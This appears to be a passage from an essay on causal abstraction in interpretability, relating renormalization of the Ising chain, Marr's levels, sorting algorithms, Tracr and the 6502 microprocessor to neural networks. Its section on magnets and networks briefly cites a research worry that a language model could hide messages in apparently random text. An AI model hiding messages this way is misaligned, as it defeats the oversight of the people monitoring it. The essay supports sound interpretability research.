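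The decimated chain doesn't predict how the original chain behaves before it reaches equilibrium. In the original chain, a change in s1 can't affect s3 until s2 has been updated. In the decimated chain, under the same updating rule, s1 acts on s3 directly. The decimated chain is therefore an exact abstraction if the outcome is the state after many updates, but not if it is the state after the next few.

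Méloux and colleagues test something simpler than decimation. They set the temperature and external field of an 8-by-8 grid and compare the resulting magnetization in the low-level and high-level models. The low-level simulator can let atoms vibrate, but they keep the atoms still for the benchmark, so the two models are nearly identical. The test mainly checks whether a metric detects the error when the high-level model has twice the correct coupling.

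Their proof about chains of abstractions is more useful for renormalization because it can bound the error from repeated approximate coarse-graining. If the interventions sampled at each level match up suitably, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the individual steps. Renormalization also concerns whether a given error grows or shrinks from one step to the next, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't address.

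### Coarse-graining neural networks

The idea that deep networks do something like renormalization is attractive because both seem to replace fine detail with coarser features, step by step. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made this idea precise for restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks with a visible layer for the data and a hidden layer. Training adjusts the connections until the machine gives visible patterns roughly the same probabilities as they have in the data. Renormalization schemes of a kind invented by the physicist Leo Kadanoff couple the original spins to a smaller set of new spins and then sum over the originals. Mehta and Schwab showed that each such scheme corresponds to a Boltzmann machine whose hidden units serve as the new spins. For the Ising chain, they described a stack of layers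 in which each layer contains the spins that survive from the layer below, and the connections follow the tanh rule.

This mapping is about probabilities. The machines learn without labels, so there is no task whose answers a coarse description could preserve, and Mehta and Schwab didn't consider interventions. Exactness is also a weaker condition than it sounds. A step in Kadanoff's scheme is exact if, for each arrangement of the old spins, the factors that link it to the possible arrangements of the new spins add up to 1. New spins set by tossing coins would meet this condition but carry no information about the magnet. A good coarse-graining also has to keep the large-scale features, and the mapping doesn't guarantee that a trained machine keeps them.

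Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) raise two other objections in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They point out that deep learning has no agreed notion of scale, and that earlier proposals for trained networks left out the rescaling step, which is needed to determine which parameters are relevant.

Their own method applies to very wide networks trained with random noise, so each training run produces a somewhat different function from inputs to outputs. They split this function into modes (patterns of variation across the inputs), then remove the weakest modes and rescale the rest. This lets them calculate how a network's error falls as training data grows. With enough data, the effects of a small non-linear term in their theory fade, and the networks behave like a simpler, solvable model. The method describes predictions averaged over many networks and datasets. It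 doesn't identify which units in a particular network carry which information, so it can't be used to choose what to swap in an interchange intervention.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) coarse-grain the neurons themselves. They trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 97 and studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only later starts to answer new ones correctly. Because neurons have no positions, and so no neighbors to merge, they calculated a coupling for each pair of neurons from how the training error responds when both change in strength. They then arranged the neurons in a line, with strongly coupled ones close together, and merged neighbors into 250 blocks.

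They then summarized the couplings with two averages and fitted a rule for how merging changes them. Departures from the grokking point grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step in both directions they found. They used these growth rates to calculate five exponents that describe the transition, and the results were within 10 percent of direct measurements.

The agreement doesn't make the blocks a good high-level model of how the network adds. By construction, the block couplings preserve only one effect of intervention, the approximate response of the error when both neurons in a block change by the same amount. Reducing the couplings to two averages discards most of that information. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a network of 250 blocks would still add or respond to swaps correctly. Both fitted directions are also relevant, so the analysis doesn't identify any detail that becomes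 negligible under coarse-graining.

For modular addition, it seems more natural to group neurons by the frequencies that He and colleagues found in their network than to arrange them in a line based on training error. Grouping by frequency follows the computation.

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research program closer to causal abstraction. They want a guarantee that disturbances confined to the discarded details can't change a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount. A coarse-graining with this guarantee would preserve the effects of interventions, up to an error. They expect to get the guarantee first for toy models, and they accept that networks may not have fixed points.

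### What a magnet has and a network may lack

Decimation works so well for the Ising chain partly because all the spins follow the same rule, so one calculation covers every spin we remove. A trained network's neurons have different weights and may serve different functions. Interactions in the chain are also local. Removing s2 creates only one new coupling because s2 has only two neighbors, and removing a spin with four neighbors already creates more complicated interactions. In a fully connected layer, a neuron affects every neuron in the next layer, so a coarse model that removed the neuron but preserved its exact effect could need interactions among all of them.

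Chen and colleagues' line of neurons shows that a substitute for locality can be weak. They order the neurons to put strongly coupled ones together, but the closest 2.5 percent of pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5 percent. In the Ising chain, spins that aren't neighbors have no direct coupling.

Locality helps to separate the scales. When K is 1, the correlation between two spins falls by 24 percent with each extra step, so it is only about 1 percent for spins 16 places apart, and a single spin hardly matters far away. Greenspan and colleagues describe scales as separated when microscopic details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behavior. A neural network may not have this separation. Training can make the output depend on a direction in the activations that varies very little on ordinary inputs, and a coarse model that keeps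 only the largest sources of variation would miss it. One worry that Greenspan and colleagues list is that a language model could hide messages in apparently random text.

Sometimes a network's details hardly matter for another reason, such as the canceling of noise across neurons in He and colleagues' modular addition network. This resembles the averaging that makes individual molecules unimportant to the pressure of a gas. The canceling explains why the exact starting angle of each neuron's wave hardly matters as long as the angles are well spread out. Unlike a high score on interchange interventions, it also lets us predict when the explanation should fail, for instance if we remove so many neurons that the noise no longer cancels.

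In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, a commentary on the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman's book *A Middle Way*, Woodward suggests, however, that simple averages fail when it matters how the parts are organized, such as which parts connect to which. Batterman argues that scientists then need a middle level between the smallest parts and the whole. For the modular addition network, the groups of neurons that share a frequency are a plausible middle level. Averaging works within each group, but averaging over all the neurons would destroy the circles.

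### Autonomy, reduction or both?

Batterman mainly asks how systems that differ at a small scale can show the same pattern at a large one. Woodward reads this as asking what explains autonomy. Woodward's example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of both water and oil. The molecular details matter only for fixing a few numbers, such as the viscosity. Similarly, describing the decimated Ising chain requires only K' from the level below, whether the original couplings were all 1.28 or alternated between 1 and 2.

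A reductionist could call this a successful reduction, since we derived K' from the original chain just by adding up weights. Woodward would accept the derivation but deny that it counts against autonomy. In his view, reducibility and autonomy are largely independent, because a theory can follow from a lower-level one and still need very little information from it. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that psychology is autonomous only if it doesn't reduce to neuroscience. Woodward objects that this makes the success of psychology a kind of miracle for neuroscience. Explaining why the lower-level details don't matter removes the miracle, so it supports autonomy in Woodward's sense but undermines it in Fodor's.

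Batterman is less interested in deciding which side is right. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, report that he thinks philosophers' focus on reduction distorts scientific practice, and that the choice between working bottom-up and top-down is a false one. Reductionists often reply that a middle level must be dispensable in principle, because we can combine the map from bottom to middle with the map from middle to top. This is true of the Ising chain, where raising tanh K to the eighth power lets us go directly to a chain of every eighth spin. Woodward responds by asking why scientists keep using middle levels in practice. In two dimensions the reason is clear, because each step creates new couplings, and physicists keep the calculation manageable by deciding at each step which ones to drop.

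Those decisions also make the reduction depend partly on high-level assumptions. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) justifies dropping the extra terms in two dimensions by assuming that the model keeps its form near a fixed point, which is an assumption about the coarse description we are trying to derive. Woodward doubts that a derivation explains high-level behavior from low-level resources alone if it relies on high-level information. So the one-dimensional chain supports both reduction and autonomy, while the two-dimensional calculation supports autonomy more clearly than it supports reduction.

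Woodward also asks whether his notion of conditional irrelevance captures what physicists mean by relevance. The Ising chain suggests that it does so only in part. Once we know that K' is 0.94, the original couplings make no further difference to the odd spins, because K' already summarizes their effect. This is conditional irrelevance. When physicists call a weak coupling irrelevant near K = 0, they mean that its effects fade with distance. This is true without holding anything else fixed, so no coarse variable is needed to summarize those effects.

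Living things are also stable partly because selection, as Woodward notes, favors structures that maintain order despite changes in their parts. He counts learning as a form of selection, so training could similarly explain why some details of a network don't matter. Training rewards correct answers, so we should expect the answers to stay correct under the kinds of variation that occurred during training. But an interchange intervention may put the network into a state that never arose in training. If the network's output still matches the algorithm's, rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself explain why.

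## Sorting a list: Marr's three levels

Training rewards a network for what it computes, while interchange interventions test how it does so. The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) made this distinction central to cognitive science. Marr argued that a complete understanding of an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels. The first, computational theory, covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second, representation and algorithm, covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The third, hardware implementation, covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

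Marr's example is a cash register, which computes addition. It represents numbers as decimal numerals, adds the last digits first and carries. The register runs this algorithm on wires and transistors, but a child adding on paper may follow the same one.

To explain why the register adds rather than multiplies, Marr lists what shoppers expect. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for them in two piles costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition, but as abstract rules they also fit other operations. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also have a zero, ignore order and grouping, and allow refunds, yet it would charge $1.26 for two $1 items. A fact about the shop rules this register out, namely that someone who pays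 for the two items separately hands over $2.

### Two ways to sort three numbers

Suppose a device receives three different numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and returns them in increasing order. One suitable algorithm is bubble sort, which compares neighboring numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger. Three comparisons are enough for three numbers. As a causal model, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

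- C: is x1 > x2? If so, (a1, a2) = (x2, x1); otherwise (a1, a2) = (x1, x2).
- D: is a2 > x3? If so, (b2, b3) = (x3, a2); otherwise (b2, b3) = (a2, x3).
- E: is a1 > b2? If so, the output is b2, a1, b3; otherwise it is a1, b2, b3.

Another algorithm gives each number a rank by counting how many of the others are smaller. It also starts with C, but its other comparisons are F (is x1 > x3?) and G (is x2 > x3?):

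r1 = 1 + C + F, r2 = 1 + (1 − C) + G, r3 = 1 + (1 − F) + (1 − G)

The number with rank 1 goes first, the number with rank 2 second, and the number with rank 3 last.

Both algorithms produce the same output for every input, so both turn 5, 2, 7 into 2, 5, 7. But their outputs differ if we run them on 5, 2, 7 and force C to be 0, the value it has when the input is 2, 5, 7. Bubble sort then skips its first swap. Its second comparison changes nothing, but its third swaps 5 and 2, so it still outputs 2, 5, 7. The ranking algorithm assigns rank 1 to 5 and rank 2 to 2, and no later step corrects this, so it outputs 5, 2, 7.

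| Algorithm | Output for 5, 2, 7 | Output with C forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2, 5, 7 | 2, 5, 7 |
| Ranking | 2, 5, 7 | 5, 2, 7 |

Bubble sort doesn't always recover from this intervention. Given 7, 2, 5, it returns 2, 7, 5. Some versions also stop after the first pass through the list that makes no swaps. On 5, 2, 7 with C forced to 0, such a version would stop after one pass and give the same wrong answer as ranking. So "bubble sort" names a family of causal models, much like the template for modular addition.

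Marr also expected different algorithms to fail in different ways. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on perception convinced them that the first was wrong, but they kept the same computational theory. Such experiments work because people's perception fails under difficult conditions. A device that always sorts correctly gives us fewer clues about its algorithm, so we have to cause errors ourselves.

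### From bubble sort to behavior

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort on lists of any length to show how an algorithm turns into a description of behavior. Their low-level model has infinitely many variables, most of them blank for any particular list. The first row of variables holds the input, and each later row holds the list after one more pass. Other variables record the comparisons and the number being carried to the right. If the input is 7, 5, 2, the second row is 5, 2, 7, and every row after that is 2, 5, 7.

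The first step drops the comparisons and the carried numbers, leaving only the rows. In each pass, every position except the last then receives either the number in the next position or the largest number from the start of the list through its own position, whichever is smaller. The last position receives the largest number in the list.

Next, they merge all the later values of each position into one variable that contains the position's history. For the first position, this is 5, 2, 2, 2 and so on. These variables depend on one another in a circle, because the histories have to fit together into one run of the algorithm. Finally, they replace each history with the value it settles on, which for the first position is 2. Only the input list and the sorted list remain.

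We can reconstruct much of Marr's scheme from this series. The network or circuit is the low-level model. An algorithm is an abstraction of it that keeps some intermediate variables, and removing them all leaves the input–output function. A behavioral description is therefore also a causal model, the coarsest one that still gives the full output for every input. We could make it coarser by merging values, for example by recording only whether the first output is below 10.

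Behavioral explanations can be good causal explanations. The output begins with 2 because 2 was the smallest input, and if we had replaced the 2 with a 6, the output would have begun with 5. Lorenz and Tull treat the relation between inputs and outputs as one of many queries we can answer with a causal model. With an algorithm, we can also answer queries about what would happen if an intermediate step were changed.

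The behavioral model can even be wrong about interventions on the outputs. Suppose the list is 7, 5, 2 and someone resets the first position to 4 after every pass. Later comparisons copy the 4 into the second position, and the list settles at 4, 4, 7. A model in which each output depends only on the input predicts 4, 5, 7. So we must restrict the final abstraction to interventions on the input, or on the whole output at once.

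The mathematical function for sorting pairs each list with its sorted version. It becomes a causal model only when we add the claim that setting the input brings about the output. For a similar reason, Geiger and colleagues don't count recursive functions, a mathematical way of defining what is computable, as computational models.

### Ranking inside a transformer

The ranking algorithm also exists as a neural network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights without training. In its sorting program, the first attention layer compares every number with every other number. Next, a layer of ReLU units converts the results into a target position for each number, and the second attention layer moves the numbers to those positions. A final layer does nothing. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own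 set of directions in the activations, so we know the abstraction map in advance, as we did for the hand-built equality network. Méloux and colleagues include a related program in their benchmark.

Ranking suits a transformer because the comparisons are independent, so a single layer can make them all at once. In bubble sort, the third comparison depends on the results of the first two. Marr placed this difference between parallel and serial processing at the level of the algorithm, and observed that some algorithms suit some hardware better than others.

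The compiled program also needs a rule for a case that our causal model left open, in which an intervention gives two numbers the same rank. In the language that Lindner and colleagues use, a position assigned two numbers receives their average, and a position assigned none receives 0. On the input 5, 2, 7, changing only the target of the 5 from second place to first would make the program output 3.5, 0, 7. An ordinary description of the algorithm can leave out ties because they never arise when the numbers are all different, but testing the algorithm by intervention requires a rule for them.

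In another *Tracr* experiment, Lindner and colleagues compressed the sorting network into fewer dimensions. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched those of the original. The original had a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed network stored the target position as a quantity along a single direction.

As with the clock and the pizza, it isn't obvious whether the two networks count as using the same algorithm. For Marr, the choice of representation matters because it makes some operations easy and others hard. Decimal numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10, binary numerals do the same for powers of 2, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. By this standard, the two networks differ at Marr's second level. But a causal model can include a variable for the target position without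 specifying how the network encodes it, and such a model might describe both networks. Lindner and colleagues measured how similar the layers' outputs were, which doesn't test whether one causal model describes both networks.

### More than three levels

Marr's middle level therefore contains at least two levels of abstraction, one that includes the encoding and one that leaves it out. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four "nearly independent" levels rather than three, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before realizing those mechanisms in hardware. Geiger and colleagues give an example from machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent is a general training method, Adam is a more specific version of it, and a program that runs Adam also has to fix details such as the step size.

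We can chain abstractions of this kind. Suppose M is an abstraction of L, with maps τ1 and ω1, and H is an abstraction of M, with maps τ2 and ω2. Applying the consistency condition twice gives

τ2(τ1(Run(L, i))) = τ2(Run(M, ω1(i))) = Run(H, ω2(ω1(i)))

so H is also an abstraction of L. For the compiled sorter, the chain leads from the weights to the ranking program and from there to the input–output behavior. The equation covers only interventions that have a translation at both steps, so a long chain may leave few of them. Forcing a comparison has a translation in the ranking program but none in the behavioral model.

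Abstractions can't always be ordered from lower to higher level. For example, we can simplify the ranking model by keeping only r1 or only r3 as an intermediate variable. Each smaller model correctly describes what happens when we intervene on its one rank and leave the other ranks to their usual rules. Both are more abstract than the full ranking model and less abstract than the behavior. But neither is a constructive abstraction of the other, because if the first number has rank 1, the third could have rank 2 or 3.

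Marr described the levels as coupled "only loosely", since there is a wide choice at each one. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that researchers have since argued at length about how independent they are. In terms of abstraction, the levels are loosely coupled only from the top down. Many algorithms can perform the same task, and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. But a particular network, together with a map that satisfies the consistency condition, determines the algorithm's rules and therefore the behavior. An engineer can treat the levels as nearly independent before building the system, but not once the network exists.

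### Why compute this?

The behavioral model captures only half of Marr's top level because it specifies what the system computes, but not why that is the right thing to compute. Two conditions completely define sorting: the output contains the same numbers as the input, and no number is larger than the one after it. Whether these are the right conditions depends on what the list is for. If the list's owner only looks at the smallest number, most of the sorting is unnecessary, but no intervention inside the device would reveal this.

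The same is true of the cash register. If the shop starts giving customers every third item free, paying for three items in two piles costs more than paying for them together. One of Marr's conditions then fails, and simple addition is no longer the right function. Nothing inside the register has changed, and every causal abstraction of it is as accurate as before.

We could try to include the "why" by adding the shop, its customers and the register's designers to the causal model. The model might then show that the designers chose addition because of what shoppers expect, and that other expectations would have led to a different machine. That would explain where the register came from, but the claim that addition is the only function that meets certain conditions is mathematical, and no intervention could make it false. Geiger and colleagues assume that computational explanation is a kind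 of causal explanation, and acknowledge that the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini, Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi deny this. The assumption seems safe for "what" and "how", but less so for "why".

People can also disagree about what a system is for while agreeing about what it does. Marr thought the main job of vision was to describe the shapes and positions of things. The psychologist Shimon Edelman objects that the boundaries between objects depend partly on the observer's interpretation, so recovering the three-dimensional structure of objects is a poor candidate for vision's purpose. Better maps of the visual system wouldn't settle this dispute by themselves.

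### Marr's levels for language models

For a language model, one obvious candidate for the "why" is the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) base their computational level on this objective. Their algorithmic level covers representations and processes, which they suggest inferring from errors and similarity judgments, as psychologists do with people. Their implementation level covers artificial neurons and circuits.

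We can successfully predict some of a model's behavior from its training objective. For example, we would expect a model to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when the answer was 29, which is less common in ordinary text.

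However, this differs slightly from Marr's "why". Marr wanted to show that a function is appropriate for its task, and the appropriate function here is counting, whatever the answer. The training objective explains what caused the model to depart from that function, whereas Marr's argument about the cash register would apply to any register, whoever built it.

The objective also leaves much unexplained. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that people already seem to have a description of models at all three of Marr's levels, since they know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the objective. Yet they can't predict many of a model's abilities from its objective, training data and architecture. In terms of causal abstraction, the missing explanation lies between the multiplications and the behavior, where Marr's scheme has only one level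 but there may be many.

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes the stricter demand that a computational-level theory explain why the computation is appropriate for the system. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context, and researchers often calculate it with a language model and use it to study how people process language. The paper argues that these numbers don't amount to a computational-level theory because they don't provide that explanation, even though they can predict behavior well.

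*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defends a more modest use of the top level. A system of symbols and rules, such as a grammar, might correctly describe the problem that people solve even if the mechanism is closer to a neural network that only approximates the rules. This position is coherent, but a match in behavior supports the symbolic account only as a description of the problem. Interventions supported a stronger claim about Left and Right in the equality network.

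Researchers also disagree about which methods belong to which level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) assigns prompting to the computational level and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to the implementation level. Ku and colleagues likewise list activation patching, another name for interchange interventions, under implementation. Geiger and colleagues instead describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability in terms of Marr's algorithmic level. An interchange intervention involves both the implementation and algorithmic levels, because the experimenter changes activations to test a claim about an algorithm, and the result concerns how the two levels are related.

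Another criticism is that Marr's bottom level, implementation, contains too much. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes five levels for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, splits implementation into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions that serve an organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. It also equates Marr's computational level with input–output behavior. The scheme therefore treats the environment as part of implementation, although Marr needed it at the computational level to explain why a system should compute one function and not another.

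## A microprocessor: levels of abstraction and levels of parts

Marr put all the physical parts of a system on one level, but parts usually have smaller parts. The MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple II computer, has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, and many gates make a larger unit, such as the one that does arithmetic. Programmers can ignore these parts and describe the chip by its instructions, such as "copy a number from memory" or "add two numbers".

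Transistors, gates and program instructions do not form a single hierarchy. A gate is made of transistors, but a variable in a program, such as the number of lives left in a game, need not correspond to any fixed part of the machine.

### From transistors to gates

In one common gate on such a chip, the output wire stays at a high voltage unless at least one of two transistors connects it to ground. Each transistor does so when its own input is high, so the output is high only when both inputs are low. If we write 1 for high and 0 for low, this is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

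Describing several components as a logic gate with values of 0 and 1 groups the components into one object and merges a range of voltages into two values. We can do either without the other. Describing a single wire as 0 or 1 discards detail but doesn't move to a larger object. We can also describe the whole gate by listing the exact voltage at every point in it, without discarding any detail about the voltages.

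Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, separates levels of abstraction from levels of parts by distinguishing variables from things. Causes and effects are variables, such as the voltage on a wire, while wholes and parts are things, such as gates and transistors. An abstraction map relates the values of variables, so it doesn't by itself imply that one thing is part of another.

### Finding the components

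Philosophers known as mechanists define levels by parts. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized so that together they produce some behavior. One thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. The retina is a component of the eye, light-sensitive rod cells are components of the retina, and a chain of molecular reactions explains how a rod responds to light. These levels are local to a mechanism, so a gate is at a lower level than the arithmetic unit that contains it, but it makes no sense to ask whether the gate is at the same level as a rod cell.

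To find out whether something is a component, scientists disable or stimulate it and observe the whole. They also change what the whole is doing and observe the part, as when they scan the brain of someone doing a task. On the chip, disabling the arithmetic unit prevents addition, and making the chip add sets the unit's gates switching. Disabling alone is weaker evidence, because cutting the power also prevents addition, but we would normally call the power supply a background condition rather than a part of the adding mechanism.

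Craver and Bechtel deny that these experiments reveal causation between levels. We usually expect a cause to be distinct from its effect, to come before it and not to depend on it. But the unit's adding consists of the gates' switching, so the two aren't distinct, and changing either changes the other. Craver and Bechtel grant that none of these arguments is decisive. Causal abstraction fits their view, since the intervention map ω treats "set A and B to 2" and "set S to 4" as two descriptions of one intervention rather than as cause and effect.

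Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the 6502 microprocessor while it ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not another game. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that these transistors do general jobs that only some programs need, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors.

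Experimenting in both directions would not prevent this mistake. Removing the transistors stops the game, and running the game uses them. They are components of the mechanism that runs Donkey Kong, but the experiments don't establish what they do in it.

Causal abstraction allows the same mistake. Geiger and colleagues show that a lesion study, in which researchers damage a part to learn its function, amounts to testing a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output and whether the part is intact. Here, the rule is that the game runs unless it is Donkey Kong and the transistor is missing. This model could be right about every game tested without explaining anything about how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

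A more informative hypothesis might be that a certain register, a small store on the chip, holds the player's horizontal position. We could test it with an interchange intervention, by copying the register's contents from one moment of the game to another and checking whether the player moves to the predicted place. *The Giant Hippocampus* counts activation patching among methods that produce "correlation maps" of a system. That seems unfair, since patching is an intervention. But removing a transistor is also an intervention, so the hypothesis must also specify what the part does.

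The wiring provides another kind of evidence. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) describes an algorithm that sorted transistors into types using only their positions and connections. In the region around three of the chip's registers, one type stored bits, two others mostly turned 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. This evidence concerns the parts' general functions and would be the same whichever game was running.

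### A variable without a fixed place

Suppose a game keeps the number of lives at memory address 16. The programmer could move it to address 40 and change every instruction that refers to it. The game would play exactly as before, and "set lives to 5" would still be a sensible intervention, but it would mean writing to address 40 instead of address 16. We can describe both versions with the same high-level model by changing only the abstraction map.

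The number can also move within a single run. To subtract a life, the processor might copy the number from memory into a register, subtract 1 there and copy the result back. If there were 3 lives, the register contains 2 and the memory cell still contains 3 just before the processor copies the result back. If an experimenter writes 5 into the cell at that moment, the processor immediately overwrites it with 2. The model in terms of lives gives the wrong result for this intervention, so we must restrict interventions to the moments between complete steps of the program.

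Variables and memory cells needn't match one to one, either. Each cell on this kind of machine holds a number from 0 to 255, so a score of 300 needs two cells, the first holding 1 and the second holding 44 (1 × 256 + 44 = 300). If we copy only the second cell from a run with a score of 600 (2 × 256 + 88) into the run with a score of 300, we get 344, which is neither score. Conversely, a single cell can hold eight yes-or-no variables, one in each bit.

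Some programs store a variable's current address in another cell, called a pointer, so that the variable can move while the program runs. For each such variable, the abstraction map then depends on the pointer and every cell it might point to. If two variables move around the same stretch of memory, their groups of cells overlap, so the abstraction is not constructive unless we first re-describe the memory.

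By contrast, the chip's registers stay in place, so an instruction-level description can contain some variables that belong to fixed parts and others, such as the number of lives, that don't. Méloux and colleagues' benchmark includes maps from the 6502's transistors to its gates and to its instruction set.

### One ladder or several?

The number of lives belongs to what Robertson and Wilson call a descriptive level, an idea they associate with the philosophers David Lewis and Christian List. The contents of the memory cells, together with the program, determine the number of lives, but the number of lives doesn't determine the contents of all the cells. This relation doesn't involve parts. Descriptive levels needn't fall into a single order, as we saw with the two smaller ranking models.

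Robertson and Wilson object that descriptive levels are easy to create, because dropping a decimal place produces a new one without teaching us anything. Causal abstraction also requires the coarser description to predict the effects of interventions. Rounding numbers down before adding them failed this test in an earlier example. But the three-variable model of Donkey Kong passes, so the test doesn't exclude every uninformative level.

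Angela Potochnik proposes giving up the framework of explanatory levels. Markus Eronen would replace it with more specific notions of scale and composition. Woodward wants to keep talk of levels but distinguishes three ideas behind it: what is part of what, which details we can ignore, and which calculations are manageable. These often coincide, but not always. Nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules, but chemists need to know a great deal about the electrons and can ignore most of what happens inside a nucleus once they know its mass and charge.

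We lose little by adopting Potochnik's proposal for the 6502. Once we have said which components make up which, and which details make no further difference to the program, we don't need to call the result a "level". The word can also mislead readers into thinking that whatever is more abstract must be larger.

Craver and Bechtel hold that causes and effects are always at the same level, while Woodward thinks that a variable belonging to a whole can affect variables belonging to its parts, as when the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the ion channels in the membrane. Woodward requires conditional irrelevance here too, meaning that every way of realizing the higher-level value must have the same effect.

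In the game, running out of lives makes certain transistors switch. Woodward could call this downward causation. Craver and Bechtel would say that running out of lives consists of a change in some memory cells, and that this change causes the switching. On both accounts, setting the number of lives to 0 would have the same effects. Causal abstraction depends only on claims about the effects of such interventions, so we don't have to choose between the two accounts to use it.

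### Parts and variables in a network

A transformer's layers are parts of it, and the neurons and attention heads (separate units that move information between positions in the text) are parts of the layers. Researchers can remove any of these parts and observe the effect. The rotated subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) finds are not parts in this sense. In the equality network, the coordinates for Left and Right were spread over the same neurons, so neither was a smaller piece of the layer.

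In a language model, most neurons are in blocks called MLPs, which alternate with attention. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how such a neuron affects the rest of the model. It adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. Suppose a high-level variable corresponds to a direction u in the residual stream. If neuron j has activation aj and fixed vector wj, the neurons together contribute

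a1(u · w1) + a2(u · w2) + a3(u · w3) + …

to the variable, and the attention heads and the original input contribute the rest. Every neuron whose vector isn't perpendicular to u affects the variable.

One neuron can also affect several variables. Suppose two variables lie along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron's vector is (0.6, 0.8). With an activation of 5, the neuron adds 3 to the first variable and 4 to the second. Removing the neuron changes both, so an experimenter who wants to change only the first has to adjust several neurons together or edit the residual stream directly.

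This resembles the memory cell that held eight yes-or-no variables, but each bit in that cell belonged to just one variable, so looking at individual bits restored the match between parts and variables. Looking at smaller parts doesn't help with a rotation, because a neuron's activation is a single number that contributes to both variables.

### Can a mechanism be abstract?

The philosophers Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that abstract explanations can be fully mechanistic. In their view, even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because it has to explain a general phenomenon rather than one occurrence of it. Part of explaining the phenomenon is identifying which causal powers of the components matter to it. On this view, we could treat the first layer of the equality network as an ordinary component, and Left as one way it can affect the answer.

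Daniel Weiskopf had defended the opposing view in 2011. Psychologists often build models from a system's functional properties, which may not match the way its parts are organized. Weiskopf argued that such models can be good explanations without being mechanistic. By this standard, the circuit of Left, Right and Answer could explain the trained network well without describing its mechanism.

Boone and Piccinini's approach can accommodate rotated subspaces, but with some drawbacks. If the component is the whole layer, we learn only that the left pair is compared somewhere in that layer. The organization that mechanists emphasize is then a relation between directions in the activations rather than between separate parts.

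People want mechanistic explanations partly to predict what happens when a part breaks. The circuit alone doesn't predict the effect of removing the fifth neuron. The circuit together with the rotation does better, because the rotation specifies how much that neuron contributes to Left and to Right. So the abstraction can reasonably be called mechanistic as long as the map counts as part of the explanation. Weiskopf's description better fits an explanation that includes only the circuit.

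Woodward raises a different doubt about variables that are spread over many parts. A higher-level cause may need a kind of coherence, as when a heat bath acts on all the molecules of a gas in a coordinated way. A scattered variable that could be measured or manipulated only piece by piece would lack this coherence. Woodward admits he does not know how to state the condition precisely. The variable Left seems to meet it, because replacing one object in the left pair is enough to change whether the pair matches, without adjusting individual neurons. A subspace that corresponded to no describable change in the input would be more suspect.

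### Are neurons cleaner than they looked?

These difficulties would shrink if variables lined up with neurons, but in 2023 the common view was that they didn't. Anthropic (2023) wrote that neurons aren't natural units for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to express the activations in more readable units.

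Several results from 2026 favor neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these units have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

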